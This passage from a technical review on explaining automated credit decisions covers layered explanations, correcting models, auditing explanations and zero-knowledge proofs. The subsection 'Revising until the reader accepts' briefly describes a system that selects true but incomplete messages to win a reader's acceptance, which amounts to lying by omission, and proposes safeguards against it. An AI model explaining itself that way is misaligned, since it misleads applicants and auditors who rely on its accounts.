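XPLAIN combined the two into a specific step, checking the patient's calcium and lowering the dose if the calcium was high. Because it stored how it had derived the step, it could explain to a doctor who asked about calcium that calcium and the drug raised the same risk. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) notes that Swartout and others had developed these ideas into a broader framework, Explainable Expert Systems, by 1991.

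For the scorecard, the lender could store a justification beside each entry in the points table, such as the default rates that led it to give no points for balances above 70%. The letter could omit these justifications, but a regulator who doubts the points table will want to see them. XPLAIN's method does not work for a neural network, because training adjusts the network's numbers without deriving them from written principles.

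### Layers that agree with each other

How closely an explanation follows the system's inner workings matters most when its readers have different jobs. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver and an engineer investigating the failure could not use the same explanation. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist, and nothing more, while the engineer needs a record of every subsystem.

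A layered explanation gives each reader a different account of the same decision and lets anyone move to a more detailed one. The scorecard's specification implies three layers.

| Layer | Reader | Content for the example applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Applicant | Card balances are at 80% of their limits, and there is one missed payment |
| Calculation | Applicant on request, or loan officer | All four facts, the points for each, the total of 40, the pass mark of 55, and the single changes that would have led to approval |
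| Trace | Engineer or auditor | The source of each fact, the version of the table and program, and every comparison the program made |

A shorter layer may leave things out, but it must not contradict a longer one. Every statement in the letter should follow from the calculation, and every statement in the calculation should follow from the trace. "You would have got the loan with an income of 40,000" breaks this rule, because the calculation gives 50 points, which is not enough for the loan. "We refuse anyone with balances above 70%" also breaks it, because the points table approves three combinations with balances above that level. "We usually refuse" would be consistent if the lender had checked how often it was true.

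The condition fits an example from Phillips et al., in which a professor gives a colleague the technical details of a finding and a student only the main points. The safest way to meet the condition is to generate each layer from the one below, so that the letter cannot include anything missing from the calculation.

For a large neural network, the trace exists, but nobody can derive the upper layers of the explanation from it. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what such models do and what people understand of how they work. A lender can still compare a letter with the model's behaviour, but not with an intermediate account of the calculation. The reasoning summaries that AI companies show users are not layers of this kind, because even the full reasoning text is not a trace of the computation.

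### What people do with more detail

User studies do not support showing people everything. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a 2018 study of 100 participants by Narayanan and colleagues found that people were slower and less satisfied when explanations were larger, repeated variables or introduced more new concepts. The review also warns that user studies of explanations have often produced conflicting results on trust, understanding and performance.

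*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments, a randomised series in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The experiments varied how many inputs the model used and whether participants could see how it calculated its price or only the result. The visible and hidden versions of the model worked identically.

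Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no more likely to follow it when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them. If so, a loan officer with the full points table on screen might predict the scorecard's output perfectly and still miss an absurd entry in the file.

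A smaller study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), tested explanations from language models. It gave high-school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek R1. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

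| What participants saw with the problem | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The figures for the one-sided argument, but not those for the full reasoning text, support their conclusion that reasoning texts persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The two-sided argument did best against wrong answers, but the improvement was only about 7 points. Because each group made only about 100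 judgements of wrong answers, the standard error of a difference between two groups is equally large.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how deep an explanation should go. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning text. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, so it could not show how the first model had worked. A lender that chose between letters based on how helpful applicants found them could easily choose the less faithful one.

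None of these studies involved refused applicants. The most useful thing for them to find would be a wrong fact in the file, and the four facts help with that more than the points do, so the fuller explanation should list the facts first and the arithmetic below. The lender can test this by giving readers a file with a planted error, such as a missed payment that the applicant's bank statements contradict, and counting how many find it with each version. It would need about 390 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who find the error.

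## Revising explanations and decisions

A refused applicant who reads the fuller explanation may find an error in it. The lender then has to work out whether a fact, the explanation or the model is wrong, because each needs a different correction.

| What is wrong | Example | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The applicant never missed a payment | Corrects the fact, scores the application again, and sends a new decision with new reasons |
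| The explanation | The letter promised approval at an income of 40,000, which would have brought the score only to 50 | Sends a correct letter, leaves the decision as it was, and looks for the same error in other letters |
| The model | A program misread a bank statement, or the lender has since changed the pass mark | Repairs the step or the model, reruns the cases it affected, and checks whether earlier advice still works |

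To find the cause of a dispute, staff can check any disputed fact against the evidence, then run the stored version of the model on the stored facts and compare the result with the letter sent to the applicant. If the facts are right and the letter matches the result, either the model is faulty or the applicant has misunderstood how it works.

### Withdrawing a false fact

A truth maintenance system records what each conclusion depends on, so that a program can withdraw the conclusion when one of its supports no longer holds. In Jon Doyle's influential 1979 design, one program draws conclusions and another records the reasons for each. The second program marks an item "in" if it currently has support and "out" if it does not. When a fact changes to "out", the second program uses its records to find and update everything that depended on that fact.

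Suppose the example applicant's bank statements show that the missed payment was the credit bureau's mistake.

| Item | What it rests on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment | The bureau's original record | In | Out |
| No missed payments | The bank statements | Out | In |
| 15 points for payment history | One missed payment | In | Out |
| 30 points for payment history | No missed payments | Out | In |
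| 25 points for the other three factors | Card balances, account age and income | In | In |
| Total of 40, refusal | 15 points, 25 points and the pass mark of 55 | In | Out |
| Total of 55, approval | 30 points, 25 points and the pass mark of 55 | Out | In |

The lender approves the loan. The program does not have to recalculate the points for the other three factors, because none of them depended on the false record. The lender can also use the records to find any other decision that relied on the bureau's mistake, such as a low limit on a credit card.

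"Out" means only that an item lacks support, not that it is false. If the bureau withdrew its record and no other evidence existed, "one missed payment" would become "out", but "no missed payments" would not become "in". The refusal would lose its support, and the lender would have no decision until it found out more.

Doyle's system has to keep everything it currently accepts consistent, so it can consider only one version of the facts at a time. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed this restriction by labelling each item with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. While staff are still investigating the missed payment, the program can keep both possibilities open:

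- *Approval* holds if there are no missed payments, the balances are at 80%, the oldest account is six years old and income is 35,000.
- *Refusal* holds if there is one missed payment and the balances are at 80%, since those two facts are a sufficient reason.

The program also stores combinations of statements that cannot all be true, which de Kleer calls nogood sets. "One missed payment" and "no missed payments" form such a set, so the program ignores any conclusion that depends on both and keeps the rest.

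These labels show which disputes could change the decision. Income does not appear in the label for refusal, so correcting it alone would not get the applicant the loan, although the lender should still correct the file. The number of possible sets doubles with each added assumption, which is not a problem with four facts but could be with hundreds.

Both designs need a program that works in separate steps. In a neural network, almost every internal number depends on almost every input, so the lender would have to rerun the whole network after any correction.

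### Correcting a step inside a model

In a concept bottleneck model, people can correct the estimates of the named concepts. If the model gives an applicant 0.9 for "irregular income" because two employers pay on different days, a staff member can set the value to 0 and rerun the decision.

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections to a model's concept estimates by replacing some of them with the true values, and accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. The method depends on each value representing the concept it is named after. In one version whose concepts matched their names poorly, supplying the true values slightly increased the error. Correction has no effect on a network that merely outputs concepts alongside its decision, because the decision does not depend on them.

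Results can improve overall even when a revision causes new mistakes. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program raised the value of every concept labelled as present in an image, and the model then classified the image again.

| | ImageNet photographs | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy after correction | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Wrong answers that became right | 41.1% | 60.7% |
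| Right answers that changed | 2.7% | 9.9% |

For every 100 bird photographs, the corrections fixed about 14 wrong answers and made about 8 correct ones wrong. Because a more accurate concept does not always produce a better decision, a lender should compare the decisions before and after a correction.

Some tests make correction look easier than it would be in practice. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that classifies an image from a written caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But the researchers took the added concept from the correct class, so the test simulated a helper who already knew the answer. A loan officer checking a bank statement, by contrast, does not know whether the applicant will repay.

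Corrections are less reliable when a concept's value carries information that its name does not express, a problem called leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) added a training penalty to reduce leakage, and accuracy then rose with each further group of corrected concepts. Models limited to yes-or-no concepts started with lower accuracy and improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected. According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models that let information bypass the concepts should respond less when someone corrects a concept.

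In all these tests, a program supplied the corrections from known labels. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people made the corrections. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology assessed images of skin conditions, and 104 other participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model's advice. Some blackjack players used a model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. People's corrections lowered the accuracy of the other models, but not of this one.

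That result may overstate how badly people correct errors. Furby and colleagues classed only 83 of the 243 changes by blackjack players as attempts to correct an error. The rest were adjustments, such as moving a slider to see what would happen. A lender should separate corrections from adjustments by giving staff a copy of the case to experiment on, and by requiring evidence before a change affects the real decision.

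People also have to know where to look. *Measuring What Matters* notes that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people check. One solution, proposed in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), is to store past corrections. The system compares each new case with known mistakes and either flags a likely error or applies the old correction automatically. Flagging is safer for loans because automatic reuse would change one applicant's file based on another applicant's evidence.

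### Training on corrected explanations

Correcting one case leaves the model unchanged, so the next applicant with two employers may get the same wrong estimate. In 2017 Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez published a way to correct the model itself, in which people mark the inputs that should not influence a decision. Training then minimises

error in the decisions + *λ* × (sensitivity of the output to the marked inputs)²

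where sensitivity means how much the output responds to a very small change, and a larger *λ* makes the penalty stronger.

One method penalises a network during training for relying on inputs that people have marked as ones it should not use. It was tested on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network learned to use the square and did much worse on the test images, while a network penalised for using it recovered most of the lost accuracy. If nobody knows which inputs to mark, the method can train a series of models, each penalised for relying on the inputs that earlier ones used. An expert can then choose the model whose explanations make the most sense.

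Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting proposed a version in 2019 that changes only the training data, so it works with any type of model. The model picks a case, makes a prediction and shows a LIME explanation, and a person corrects either or both. Suppose the model rightly refuses an applicant but the explanation cites the postcode. The person marks the postcode as irrelevant, and the program adds copies of the application to the training data with other postcodes and the same decision. The model can no longer use the postcode to get these cases right. In simulated tests with misleading clues like the grey squares, such copies made the models more accurate on new images.

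Neither method guarantees that the model has stopped using the marked input. A LIME explanation can be unfaithful, so the person may correct something that the model never used. The penalty of Ross and colleagues can miss an input that affects the output in abrupt steps. In the scorecard, for example, raising the applicant's balances from 80% to 81% does not change the score, so the score has zero sensitivity to balances at that point, even though the applicant lost more points for balances than for anything else. A network that responded just as abruptly to postcodes could avoid the penalty and go on using them. After retraining, the lender should change the postcodes in real applications and see whether any decisions change, since a new explanation that omits the postcode is little evidence that the model ignores it.

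### Correcting the reader's picture

Sometimes the facts, the letter and the model are all correct, but the reader is still puzzled because they imagine the system working differently. Researchers in robot planning call the remedy model reconciliation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) illustrates it with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over.

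To carry a block across a room, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. An observer who doesn't know about the risk of toppling thinks that tucking in the arm is a wasted step. Let *M*<sub>R</sub> be the robot's model of the task and *M*<sub>H</sub> the observer's picture of it. The program looks for the smallest set of corrections *E*, all of them true in *M*<sub>R</sub>, such that

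the robot's plan is the best available plan in *M*<sub>H</sub> + *E*

The search starts from what the observer believes about the robot and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until no other plan looks better than the robot's. Here a single correction is enough, namely that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in.

The smallest correction may no longer explain the plan once the observer learns more. If the observer then learns that Fetch must also crouch before moving, the plan seems to be missing a step, because the observer does not know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A longer explanation, that Fetch must crouch before moving and that tucking in the arm makes it crouch, remains valid whatever else the observer learns about the robot.

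The search can be slow because the program must recompute the best plan for every set of corrections it tries. It also needs the observer's beliefs as input. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an anytime variant that relaxes both requirements. It accepts the first set of corrections that works under some assumption about the observer's beliefs, then asks the observer questions to check that assumption. If the assumption is right, the program can stop or use the answers to look for a shorter explanation. If not, it rules out the possibilities that the answers contradict and continues searching.

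In a user study of a simulated robot crossing a floor of a building, most participants could tell from such explanations whether the robot's route was possible and whether it was the best one available. In another study, participants had to explain a route themselves while revealing as little as possible, and most chose the smallest sufficient correction.

The same approach works for the scorecard. Suppose the applicant asks why cutting the balances to 50% would not have been enough, and assumes that any figure below 70% earns the full 25 points, for a total of 65. The lender needs to correct only that assumption, by explaining that balances between 30 and 70% earn 12 points, so the total would be 52.

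### When advice expires

Advice that was correct when the lender sent it can stop working when the lender changes its model. If the pass mark rises from 55 to 60, a clean payment record would no longer be enough for the example applicant, because it would only bring the score to 55. Cutting the balances below 30% would still work, because it would bring the score to 65.

At a pass mark of 55, the scorecard has 61 cases in which changing a single band turns a refusal into an approval. At a pass mark of 60, 24 of those changes no longer lead to approval. Raising the pass mark by five points therefore invalidates 39% of the possible advice, counting every combination of bands equally.

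Retraining can have a similar effect. In 2020 Kaivalya Rawal, Ece Kamar and Himabindu Lakkaraju studied models retrained on data from a later period, from another place, or with errors corrected. All three kinds of update could invalidate advice from the leading methods of the time. They also proved that advice requiring smaller changes is less likely to remain valid after an update. On the scorecard, for example, advice that lifts an applicant only just to the pass mark fails if the mark rises. In 2021 Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed searching for changes that would still lead to approval if the model shifted by a limited amount.

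When a lender tells rejected applicants how to qualify, it could allow for later changes to its rules by recommending only steps that would put their scores at least ten points above the pass mark, or by guaranteeing to honour its advice for six months. If it does neither, its letter should at least give the date and state that the rules may change.

Changing the pass mark also makes old errors harder to correct. Suppose the lender raises the mark to 60 before the bureau admits its mistake about the missed payment. The applicant's corrected score of 55 would pass under the old rules but fails under the new ones. The lender should apply the old rules, because the applicant would have received the loan if the file had been right. It can do this only if it has kept a record of those rules.

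The program that writes explanations has to change along with the model. In *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, Schwammberger and Klös (2022) propose deriving a separate explanation model from the system's technical specification, tailoring it to each type of reader, and updating it while the system is in use whenever learning or new software changes the system's behaviour. They outline the process but do not implement it. A scorecard avoids the problem if the letters and the decisions use the same stored points table.

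### Whether a language model's explanations keep up with its behaviour

A language model cannot simply look up its current rules to explain a decision. If a lender trains a model to explain its decisions and then continues to train it, the explanations might still describe the old behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the explanations can instead follow the new behaviour, even when the training examples are out of date.

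Researchers recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a cue from the prompt, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question. They then trained the model to report these changes, while a second part of the training kept its answers close to the originals. The answers still drifted a little, so some of the recorded changes no longer matched what the model did. The table shows how often, in those cases, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour instead of the old record.

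| Task | Cue | Explanation matched current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | A hint that suggests an answer | 79% |
| Judging people's conduct in Reddit stories | An instruction that frames the story | 82% |
| Refusing or answering requests | The user's stated role | 63% |

Explanations also reflected changes that came from other training. In one experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense questions while its explanation training covered only real ones. It then explained its answers to the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A version that had never seen the nonsense questions predicted those answers only at chance level. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model reuses the computation behind its answers when it explains them. In support, they found that altering the model's internal values moved its answers and explanations in the same direction, with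 a correlation of 0.89.

The effect has limits that matter to a lender. Without the second part of the training, the model's answers drifted much further, and its explanations described its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. The effect held when at least 70% of the training explanations fitted the model's current behaviour and the rest were random errors, but it disappeared at 60%. Explanations from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, did less damage, even though they agreed with Qwen's own only 53% of the time. Qwen trained on them still described its own behaviour best, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

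Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one narrow task, and they report that an experiment with different learning rates did not fit their explanation of when the effect occurs. Unlike Self-CTRL, which trains a model until its rules and behaviour agree, their method leaves agreement to emerge by itself. A lender should therefore repeat its prediction tests after every update, using the new model's decisions.

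### Revising until the reader accepts

With any method of revision, a lender is tempted to keep changing its explanation until the complaints stop. A language model makes this easy because it can produce new reasons for each objection. If the lender keeps whichever version stops the complaints, it is choosing an explanation for its plausibility rather than its accuracy.

Even a system that makes only true statements can mislead in this way. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a program that learns to predict which explanations people will find satisfactory, then selects the set of true messages that should satisfy the reader with the least communication effort. They acknowledge, when discussing a related method, that taking advantage of what a person does not know could amount to lying by omission. Suppose the example applicant wrongly believes that the pass mark is 70. The refusal would seem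 obvious, so a program that aimed only for the applicant's acceptance of it would not mention the real mark. But the applicant would then conclude that cutting the balances below 30%, for a score of 65, was not worth the effort.

A lender can guard against this by allowing a new version only for a stated reason: a corrected fact, an error in the earlier text, a new question from the reader, or a change to the model. It should test each version against the calculation and keep all of them, with their dates and the version of the model that made the decision. The record for the example applicant might look like this:

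| Version | Day | Rules applied | Reason for the version | Decision and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Pass mark 55 | First decision | Refused with 40 points: card balances and one missed payment |
| 2 | 12 | Pass mark 55 | The applicant asked about cutting balances to 50% | Refused with 40 points: same reasons, plus the score of 52 that this change would have produced |
| 3 | 30 | Pass mark 55, although the mark rose to 60 on day 20 | The bureau withdrew the missed payment | Approved with 55 points |

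If the reasons in version 2 had differed while the facts and rules stayed the same, at least one of the two letters would have needed correcting. Anyone could see this by comparing the letters, but only if the lender had kept the first one.

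## What an auditor can verify from explanations

An auditor has to judge a whole model from decisions about many people, usually with black-box access at most. If the auditor trusts the explanations, they can serve as evidence about the model and may reveal sooner than the decisions alone that, for example, postcodes affect loans. But a provider can make its explanations look compliant even when its decisions are not, so an auditor who doesn't trust the explanations has to check them too.

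### Auditing a model with trusted explanations

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, worked out how much true explanations speed up an audit. In their framework, a company keeps its model secret but answers queries. The auditor invents an application, receives a decision and an explanation from the company, and then either submits another application or gives a verdict. The auditor knows the type of model, such as linear, but not its parameters.

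The verdict is about one feature, such as the postcode. Two applications form a responsive pair if they differ only in that feature and receive different decisions. The feature affects decisions if and only if at least one such pair exists.

Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs. If 1% of all pairs are responsive, testing 299 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one responsive pair. If only 0.01% are responsive, the auditor must test about 30,000 pairs for the same chance.

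Suppose a lender's linear model adds three weighted numbers: payment history (weight 2), unused credit (weight 2) and a postcode rating (weight 1). Each number is on a scale where most applicants are within two units of the average. An applicant who is 9 points short of approval would need a postcode rating 9 units higher if nothing else changed, and hardly any two postcodes differ that much. An auditor who changed only this applicant's postcode would keep getting refusals, even though the postcode affects the score.

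A single counterfactual explanation reveals the weight at once. In this framework, it is the nearest application that would have received the other decision, measured in a straight line. The shortest route to a flat boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight:

change = shortfall / (*w*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>² + *w*<sub>3</sub>²) × (*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, *w*<sub>3</sub>)

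Here the change is 9/(4 + 4 + 1) × (2, 2, 1), or (2, 2, 1), which adds 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 points. The postcode rating changes by 1. It would not have changed in the counterfactual if its weight were zero, so the auditor knows after one query that it affects decisions.

This works only if the counterfactual is allowed to change any feature. A letter to an applicant normally suggests only changes that the applicant can make, so it would omit the postcode however much weight it had. In the example scorecard, an auditor could not tell from the advice "have no missed payments" that income counts too. The counterfactuals that help applicants most are therefore less useful to an auditor.

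Yadav and colleagues also studied anchors, which are ranges of values around a case within which nearly every case gets the same decision. How much an anchor helps depends on which range the company reports. Suppose a model refuses everyone who earns less than 40,000, and the auditor asks about someone who earns 35,000. The company could truthfully answer "We refuse everyone between 20,000 and 35,000", but an auditor who knows that higher income helps could already infer this from the refusal. "We refuse everyone between 20,000 and 39,000" would nearly reveal the cut-off. In the worst case, every anchor is as uninformative as the first, and the auditor needs about as many queries as without explanations. With typical anchors on a standard income dataset, the auditor estimated the model's weights more accurately than without explanations, using fewer than half the queries.

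For a decision tree, the explanation is the path that the case followed. If the path includes the feature they are looking for, the auditor stops. If not, the auditor changes the case so that it takes a different branch, and asks for another explanation. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs for the largest tree on each dataset.

| Data and feature | Branching points and endpoints in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
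|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit defaults, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, type of wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All these trees used the feature. To show that a tree never uses it, the auditor would have to explore every branch, so the number of queries would grow with the size of the tree. The method can also raise a false alarm, because a tree may test a feature and reach the same decision whatever the result.

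### Checking explanations by asking more questions

These results assume that the company answers truthfully. If it answers every query from a model other than the one it uses, an auditor cannot detect this, however many queries they send. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries instead.

If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor can test an anchor by drawing random applications from its range and counting how many get the stated decision. By a standard bound, estimating that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 queries. Finding an effect that shows up in 1% of pairs took 299 pairs, or about 600 queries, without any explanations. The paper therefore advises auditors to ignore a company's anchors and test pairs if they suspect the company is lying.

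A counterfactual is easier to check in one respect, because a single query shows whether the suggested application gets the opposite decision. It can be very hard to confirm that no application closer to the original would also reverse the decision. The auditor can sample closer applications and replace the counterfactual whenever one of them does, but may never find the closest one that does.

### Auditing from collected letters

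A consumer group that collects refusal letters cannot ask the lender anything, so it has only the applications, decisions and explanations that applicants pass on. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many such cases an auditor needs.

They treat each explanation as a region *R* around the applicant and a simple rule *g* that is supposed to match the model *f* inside the region. "We refuse anyone with card balances above 70% and one missed payment" has this form, and its rule is always "refuse". A LIME explanation fits too, with a neighbourhood of the case as the region and a linear formula as the rule. The local loss is the share of cases in the region that the rule gets wrong:

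local loss = Pr[*g*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′) | *x*′ is in *R*]

The table applies this to three explanations of the example applicant's refusal, counting all 54 combinations of bands equally.

| Explanation | Share of combinations covered | Local loss |
|---|---|---|
| Balances above 70% | 18 of 54 (33%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| Balances above 70% and one missed payment | 6 of 54 (11%) | 0 |
| All four facts | 1 of 54 (2%) | 0 |

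The last explanation is perfectly accurate because it covers almost no cases. The auditor chooses a limit *γ* on the local loss, such as 10%, and tries to estimate what share of the lender's explanations exceed it. The difficulty depends mainly on locality, *λ*, the smallest share of realistic cases that any one explanation is meant to cover.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved a lower bound on the number of cases. Let *ε* be the larger of the auditor's two tolerances, one for the limit and one for the estimated share. Whatever method the auditor uses, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is below

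*c*<sub>0</sub> / (*ε* × *λ*<sup>1 − *c*<sub>1</sub>*ε*</sup>)

where *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> are constants. For small *ε*, this grows roughly as 1/*λ*. It holds even if every rule is as simple as "always refuse".

They also describe an audit that succeeds with a number of cases of the order of

1/*ε*<sub>2</sub>² + 1/(*λγ*²*ε*<sub>1</sub>²)

apart from logarithmic factors, where *ε*<sub>1</sub> is the tolerance for the limit and *ε*<sub>2</sub> the tolerance for the share. The auditor divides the cases into two groups and uses one group to test the explanations given to the other. This number also grows as 1/*λ*, so no method can do much better as explanations become narrower.

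In a simplified example, every explanation from lender A is wrong for 20% of the cases in its region. Half of lender B's explanations are always right, and the other half are wrong for 40% of their cases. If an explanation can be wrong for at most 30% of its cases, all of A's explanations pass and half of B's fail. But an auditor with only one test case per region can't tell the lenders apart, however many regions there are, because 20% of the tests will show a mismatch for either lender. With two test cases per region, the auditor can tell them apart, because both cases will be mismatches in 4% of A's regions and 8% of B's.

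The proof uses more elaborate models of this kind, for which an auditor can see as many as roughly 1/*ε* cases in a region and still learn nothing about how many explanations fail. Pooling weak evidence from many regions doesn't help. The auditor has to wait until enough cases happen to fall in the same region, which takes longer when regions are smaller.

### How narrow an accurate explanation can be

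With the scorecard, an explanation can cover a ninth of all combinations and never be wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg built a dataset on which this is impossible. Each case is a point described by *d* numbers, and the points are split equally among three spheres with the same centre and slightly different radii. The model rejects the points on the middle sphere and approves the others.

The explanation for an approved point on the outer sphere consists of a ball around it and a linear rule, which puts approvals on one side of a flat boundary and refusals on the other. The spheres curve, so in a large ball no flat boundary separates them well, and the rule is wrong about at least a sixth of the cases. A lower loss requires a ball so small that it covers at most 3<sup>1 − *d*</sup> of all cases, where *d* is the number of dimensions. That is about 1 in 20,000 for 10 dimensions and 1 in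 1.2 billion for 20. With 20 dimensions and a million new cases a year, the auditor would wait more than a thousand years on average for another case in the same ball.

Real credit data need not look like this, and the paper accepts that anchors can be auditable on tables with few columns. Its lower bound has other limits as well:

- It describes the worst case. Some narrow explanations may be easier to audit, and the constants in the proof are so small that the bound shows how fast the requirement grows, not how many cases a given audit needs.
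- It requires at least one feature that varies continuously. With only 54 possible combinations, no region can cover less than the rarest one, so a lender that records only bands falls outside the theorem.
- It excludes methods based on Shapley values. An attribution of −10 points to card balances specifies neither a region nor a rule, so it makes no claim about other applicants that this kind of audit could test.
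- It assumes that the auditor cannot choose the inputs.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users without access to the model cannot guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. But the group may still be able to prove an explanation false. If a lender says it refuses anyone with balances above 70%, a single approved applicant with balances at 80% disproves the claim. The broader a lender's claims are, the sooner such a case will turn up.

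Passing the audit would not be enough reason to trust the lender, because an explanation based on card balances can match every decision of a model that actually uses postcodes.

### What further access changes

More access removes some of these obstacles, but each kind leaves something uncertain.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Collected decisions and explanations | Look for contradictions | Whether narrow explanations are accurate |
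| Choice of queries | Test any region with as many cases as necessary | Whether real applicants get their decisions from the same model |
| Stored model and inputs | Repeat real decisions and recalculate their explanations | Whether the facts on file were true, and whether this is the model that the lender used |
| Parameters and code | Read a scorecard or a small tree, and prove reasons for small networks | How a large network reaches its decisions |

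An auditor who can choose queries does not have to wait for cases to fall in the right region. About 740 queries inside a region are enough to estimate its local loss to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, whether the region covers a tenth of all applicants or one in a billion. But the queries have to be realistic, and a very small region may contain no real applicant except the one who received the explanation. The auditor then has to invent the others and may create impossible cases, a problem that also affects removal tests.

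An auditor can check the decisions that real people received by re-running the stored model. *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, a 2026 paper on the oversight of AI agents, notes that a third party can reproduce a decision from the recorded inputs if the evaluation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. Small technical changes can prevent exact reproduction. When Abolfadl converted a model to another file format, 0.26% of its decisions changed. The lender therefore has to keep the exact software as well as the model. If a language model picks words partly at random, the lender also has to store the random numbers.

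An auditor who has a scorecard's parameters can read its whole points table and needs no explanations from the lender. A neural network's parameters are much less informative to a reader, but they allow the auditor to use verifiers and other tools that require access to the model's internals. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think auditors may need this much access, or even the training data, but leave open which kinds of access would be enough.

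### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A lender may refuse such access because its model is valuable. Even answering queries exposes part of the model, since one counterfactual from a linear model reveals the ratios between all its weights. An auditor can use cryptography to check a model's explanations without seeing the model.

It relies on two tools, a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. A commitment is a short code that the lender calculates from the model's parameters and publishes in advance. Nobody can work out the parameters from the code, and the lender can't later substitute other parameters that fit it. A zero-knowledge proof then lets a checker confirm that a statement about the hidden parameters is true without learning anything else about them. A false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.

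Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, used both tools to prove LIME explanations. The lender commits to its model once. Each applicant then receives a decision, an explanation and a proof, which covers four steps:

1. *Sampling.* The lender and the applicant each contribute a secret number to the random choice of LIME's variations on the case, so neither can pick them.
2. *Weighting.* Variations closer to the applicant's case count for more. The proof checks these weights against a table of values calculated in advance.
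3. *Decisions.* The committed model produced the output for every variation.
4. *Fitting.* The linear formula fits those outputs about as well as any formula could. The lender supplies extra numbers that give a lower limit on the possible error, and the proof shows that the formula's error is close to that limit. Like the witness of a certifying algorithm, these numbers make the answer easier to check than to find.

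The researchers tested small networks, with two hidden layers of 16 units and about 500 to 700 parameters, on credit and income data with 14 to 23 inputs. With the version of LIME they recommend, a proof took about 1.2 minutes to produce and 0.11 seconds to check. Converting the networks to the whole-number arithmetic that the proofs need reduced accuracy by about 1%. A lender with 30 days to send a letter could accommodate the delay, but at that speed one server would need more than two years to produce proofs for a million decisions.

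If an applicant is far from the decision boundary, all the variations may get the same decision, leaving LIME with nothing to explain. A second version looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model around it. Its explanations were at least as faithful, but each proof took 4.85 minutes.

The proof establishes that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model. It doesn't establish that LIME's explanation is faithful, that the facts about the applicant are true, or that the lender trained the model honestly. *ZKBoost* (2026) partly addresses the training problem with a proof that a boosted-tree model came from running a stated training procedure on a committed dataset, but this proof doesn't show whether the dataset is biased.

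### The cost of proofs for other models

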